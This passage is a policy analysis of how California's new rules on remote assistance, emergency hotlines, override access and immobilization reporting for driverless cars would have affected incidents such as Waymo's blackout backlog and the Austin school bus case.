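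One remote agent for every three cars would probably have prevented the backlog. That would have meant 277 agents for the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the blackout area. If each car had one open request and the agents shared the work evenly, each car would have been at most third in line. At 30 seconds per request, the longest wait would have been a minute and a half.

The rule would also be very expensive. For the fleet Waymo had in February 2026, it would have required 1,000 agents on duty instead of about 70, most of whom would have been idle on a normal day. A limit on how long a car may wait in a traffic lane for remote guidance would address the harm more directly. The company could then choose whether to hire more agents or design its cars to need guidance less often.

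### Wrong answers

California's rules address wrong answers mostly through training. Agents may respond only to the types of request that the company has trained and certified them to handle, and the company must keep records of each agent's certifications. If an agent in California gave the same wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin, the DMV could check whether the agent had been certified to handle such questions.

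The records are not enough to determine how often remote agents give wrong answers. The rules set no accuracy standard and don't require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus. They also don't specify what the automated driving system should do when newer sensor data contradict the agent.

Agents must hold a valid driver's license, but the California DMV does not specify which country issues it. The version of SB 1246 with the staffing ratio would have required remote staff to be in the United States and hold a California license. Neither condition seems likely to have prevented the mistake in Austin, made by an agent in Michigan.

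The DMV is much stricter about teleoperators, whom it calls remote drivers. They need a permit and three years with a valid license, and must not have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for drunk driving in the past ten years disqualifies them. The company must describe when it uses remote driving and how it guards against fatigue. No matching fatigue rule covers agents, although a tired agent can also misread a camera image.

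These rules did not apply to Tesla's three remote-driving crashes, which happened in Texas. Had they applied, they might have led to better preparation, but they don't require the car to check for obstacles while a teleoperator is steering, which would have protected more directly against hitting a fence.

### Traffic violations without a driver

California police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The DMV can then request video and technical data.

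A notice isn't quite a traffic ticket, since Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* sets no fine. The notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company can contest it. Philip Koopman told ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that the argument that keeping score is enough has some validity. For him, what matters is what happens as a result.

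When a remote agent gives a car a wrong answer, the DMV's power to request data matters more than a fine. An officer who sees a car pass a school bus can't know whether an agent told the car that the bus's signals were off. Remote assistance logs aren't on the regulation's list of data the DMV may request, but the list is open-ended, so the agency could presumably ask for them.

The notice may not cover a teleoperator's mistake, because it applies only to violations that occur while the autonomous technology is engaged. It also requires an officer to observe the violation, and it is unclear whether watching a school bus video later, as police did in Austin, would count.

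### Lost links

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California must certify that each car has a link for seeking and receiving remote support. The company must monitor the car and the link continuously, using a redundant communications network. It must also describe its backups, what the automated driving system can do if the link weakens or fails, and who is responsible for dealing with a stopped car.

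This rule would help most when one mobile carrier fails. It would not necessarily have prevented Cruise's server outage of June 2022, because it doesn't mention backup servers. A similar rule might not have prevented the stoppage in Wuhan either, if that also began in a central system.

The DMV's definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't specify where the car should stop. For commercial service, companies must describe how a car whose ADS has failed would move a safe distance from the travel lanes "to the extent practicable". But a car can lose its link to remote support while its ADS still works. On Gough Street, a requirement to leave the lane after losing the link would have been more useful than a description of backups.

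### Would a faster hotline have freed the ambulance?

AB 1777 requires a company to answer its emergency line within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on public roads. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicles. Officials next to a car must also be able to reach someone within 30 seconds through a voice device in the vehicle.

Under the new deadline, San Francisco's dispatchers would have waited at most 15.5 minutes in total across their 31 calls to Waymo during the blackout, instead of more than an hour. The dispatcher who called about the car blocking Grant Avenue would have reached someone almost immediately.

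The city called Waymo at 5:28 p.m. about the car blocking the delayed ambulance, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The second call suggests that Waymo had answered the first and promised to send a team. If so, a 30-second deadline for answering calls would have saved little time, because the city was mainly waiting for someone who could move the car.

The law requires the remote operator to be able to immobilize the car, let an emergency official move it, "or" make it move as the official directs. Read literally, the "or" lets a company comply by providing only one of these capabilities. That could be immobilization, which would not help if the car were already blocking an ambulance.

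A separate provision partly addresses this gap. If a car has an override system that lets someone on the spot move it, the company must give police and firefighters access in an emergency and train them to use it. In Austin, an officer needed about 90 seconds to get into a stuck Waymo car and drive it to a garage. In San Francisco, if the company had answered by 5:29 and a trained officer or firefighter had been at the car, the street could have been clear soon after 5:30. Without a trained responder there, the ambulance would still have had to find another route or wait for the field team.

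The deadline frees an ambulance only if somebody can then move the car. The version of SB 1246 with the staffing ratio required company technicians to reach the scene within ten minutes of a first responder's request. Under that rule, a technician would have been due at the car by about 5:38. Heavy traffic and dead signals would have made the target hard to meet that evening, and companies would need crews stationed around the city.

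### Clearing an emergency area

Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message that marks an area its cars must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate the order.

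San Francisco sent similar messages about the Grant Avenue fire during the blackout, before companies had this duty. A two-minute response could have kept more cars from driving toward the fire. It would not have helped with a car already stuck there, because the deadline applies to sending the instruction, and a car waiting for remote guidance may be unable to carry it out.

The override rule may have had its first test on July 4, three days after it took effect. Mayor Lurie cited reports that manual overrides had failed, and if those reports were right, Waymo may have broken the new law. But the rule applies only in an emergency, which the law defines as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action. Waymo could argue that traffic after a fireworks show was neither sudden nor unexpected.

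### Counting immobilized cars

The DMV now collects its own figures on stuck cars. Its definition of a "vehicle immobilization" is narrower than the CPUC's definition of a stoppage event. The car must be stopped in an active travel lane and unable to continue, and it must need retrieval or a human driver, at the scene or remote.

For each immobilized car, the company reports how long it was stopped (which Waymo would not disclose after the blackout), whether remote assistance tried to move it, and how it left. The company also reports whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks, or was within 50 meters of another of its immobilized cars. The last item would reveal clusters of stopped cars like Cruise's on Gough Street.

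But the definition leaves out a car that waits 20 minutes for an agent and then drives on by itself. Of Waymo's 1,593 stops during the blackout, the company would have had to report 63 at most. Readers will therefore learn a good deal from the figures about cars that people had to rescue, but almost nothing about agents' late answers. Companies may also ask the DMV to keep parts of their reports confidential.

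### The CPUC's review of disruption plans

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has looked at large disruptions through its review of passenger safety. On January 28, 2026, Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated safety plan so that the company could expand in Northern and Southern California. On May 1, commission staff requested more information, including how Waymo protects riders during operational disruptions. Waymo replied on May 15, describing its incident response teams, its steps to limit a disruption, and its messages to riders. Staff approved the plan on August 14, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

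San Diego's transit agency had objected that Waymo's cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing the blackout. CPUC staff ruled the objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for safe driving on public roads. The CPUC did review Waymo's plans for a major disruption, but neither agency has set a limit on how quickly remote agents must answer a waiting car.

The California Public Utilities Commission could still do so in R.25-08-013, its rulemaking on robotaxi passenger service, which it opened in August 2025 and has not closed.

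### What the companies object to

Waymo argued in January that the rulemaking need not address the blackout, citing a team of incident managers on duty around the clock, with more than 100 specialists on call. These people can coordinate a response, but the filing doesn't show how many more requests from cars Waymo could handle.

The company also opposed having to provide a new 30-day attestation whenever it expands its service in a way that materially affects its safety plan. The CPUC introduced the attestation so that a fleet would gain experience on California's roads before carrying passengers. Waymo argued that established operators already have that experience. This argument is fair for the driving software but less convincing for remote support, since a larger fleet can overwhelm a system that worked well for a smaller one, as happened in December.

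In its reply to San Diego, Waymo also opposed local control, noting that the commission had already declined to give cities a veto that would create a patchwork of rules. But the industry association AVIA welcomed the DMV's regulations, Zhou (2026) reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

### Enforcement so far

The DMV's main enforcement action under the new regulations is its November restriction on Waymo's freeway driving, which concerned how the cars drove rather than how remote staff responded to them. No penalty for a slow hotline or a missed two-minute deadline appears to have become public by early December.

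The DMV cannot renew or reinstate a permit, or approve an expansion, unless the company certifies that it meets the hotline, voice-link and override requirements. This certification is only the company's promise, so the DMV could learn more by calling the hotline unannounced during a storm or a big event.

### Outside California

Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorization before running driverless vehicles commercially and to give first responders a plan for dealing with them. A good plan could speed up a handover like the one in Austin, but it would not correct a remote agent's wrong answer about a school bus.

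Federal regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong. NHTSA's crash-reporting order and the recall rules set no deadline for responding to a car's request for help and no qualifications for the person who responds. The NTSB could recommend such standards when it finishes its Austin investigation, but it cannot impose them.

### Simulated emergencies

The law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author have proposed emergency simulations before companies deploy their vehicles. California already requires companies to describe how they test their incident response plans, and the California DMV gives simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as examples. The DMV does not set a scenario or a passing score.

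A useful simulation would test every part of the remote support system under load at the same time. A regulator could have several hundred simulated cars send requests within an hour, slow down the mobile network, and have dispatchers call the hotline about a blocked ambulance. It could then measure how long the slowest cars waited, how often agents answered wrongly, and how soon someone moved the car blocking the ambulance.

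Such a test would have had a good chance of exposing the weakness behind the December backlog, because the backlog came from a predictable surge of similar questions. It would be less likely to reveal a rare misreading of a single camera image. Companies would also need to repeat the test as their fleets grow, because passing it with 300 cars is weak evidence that remote support can handle 800.
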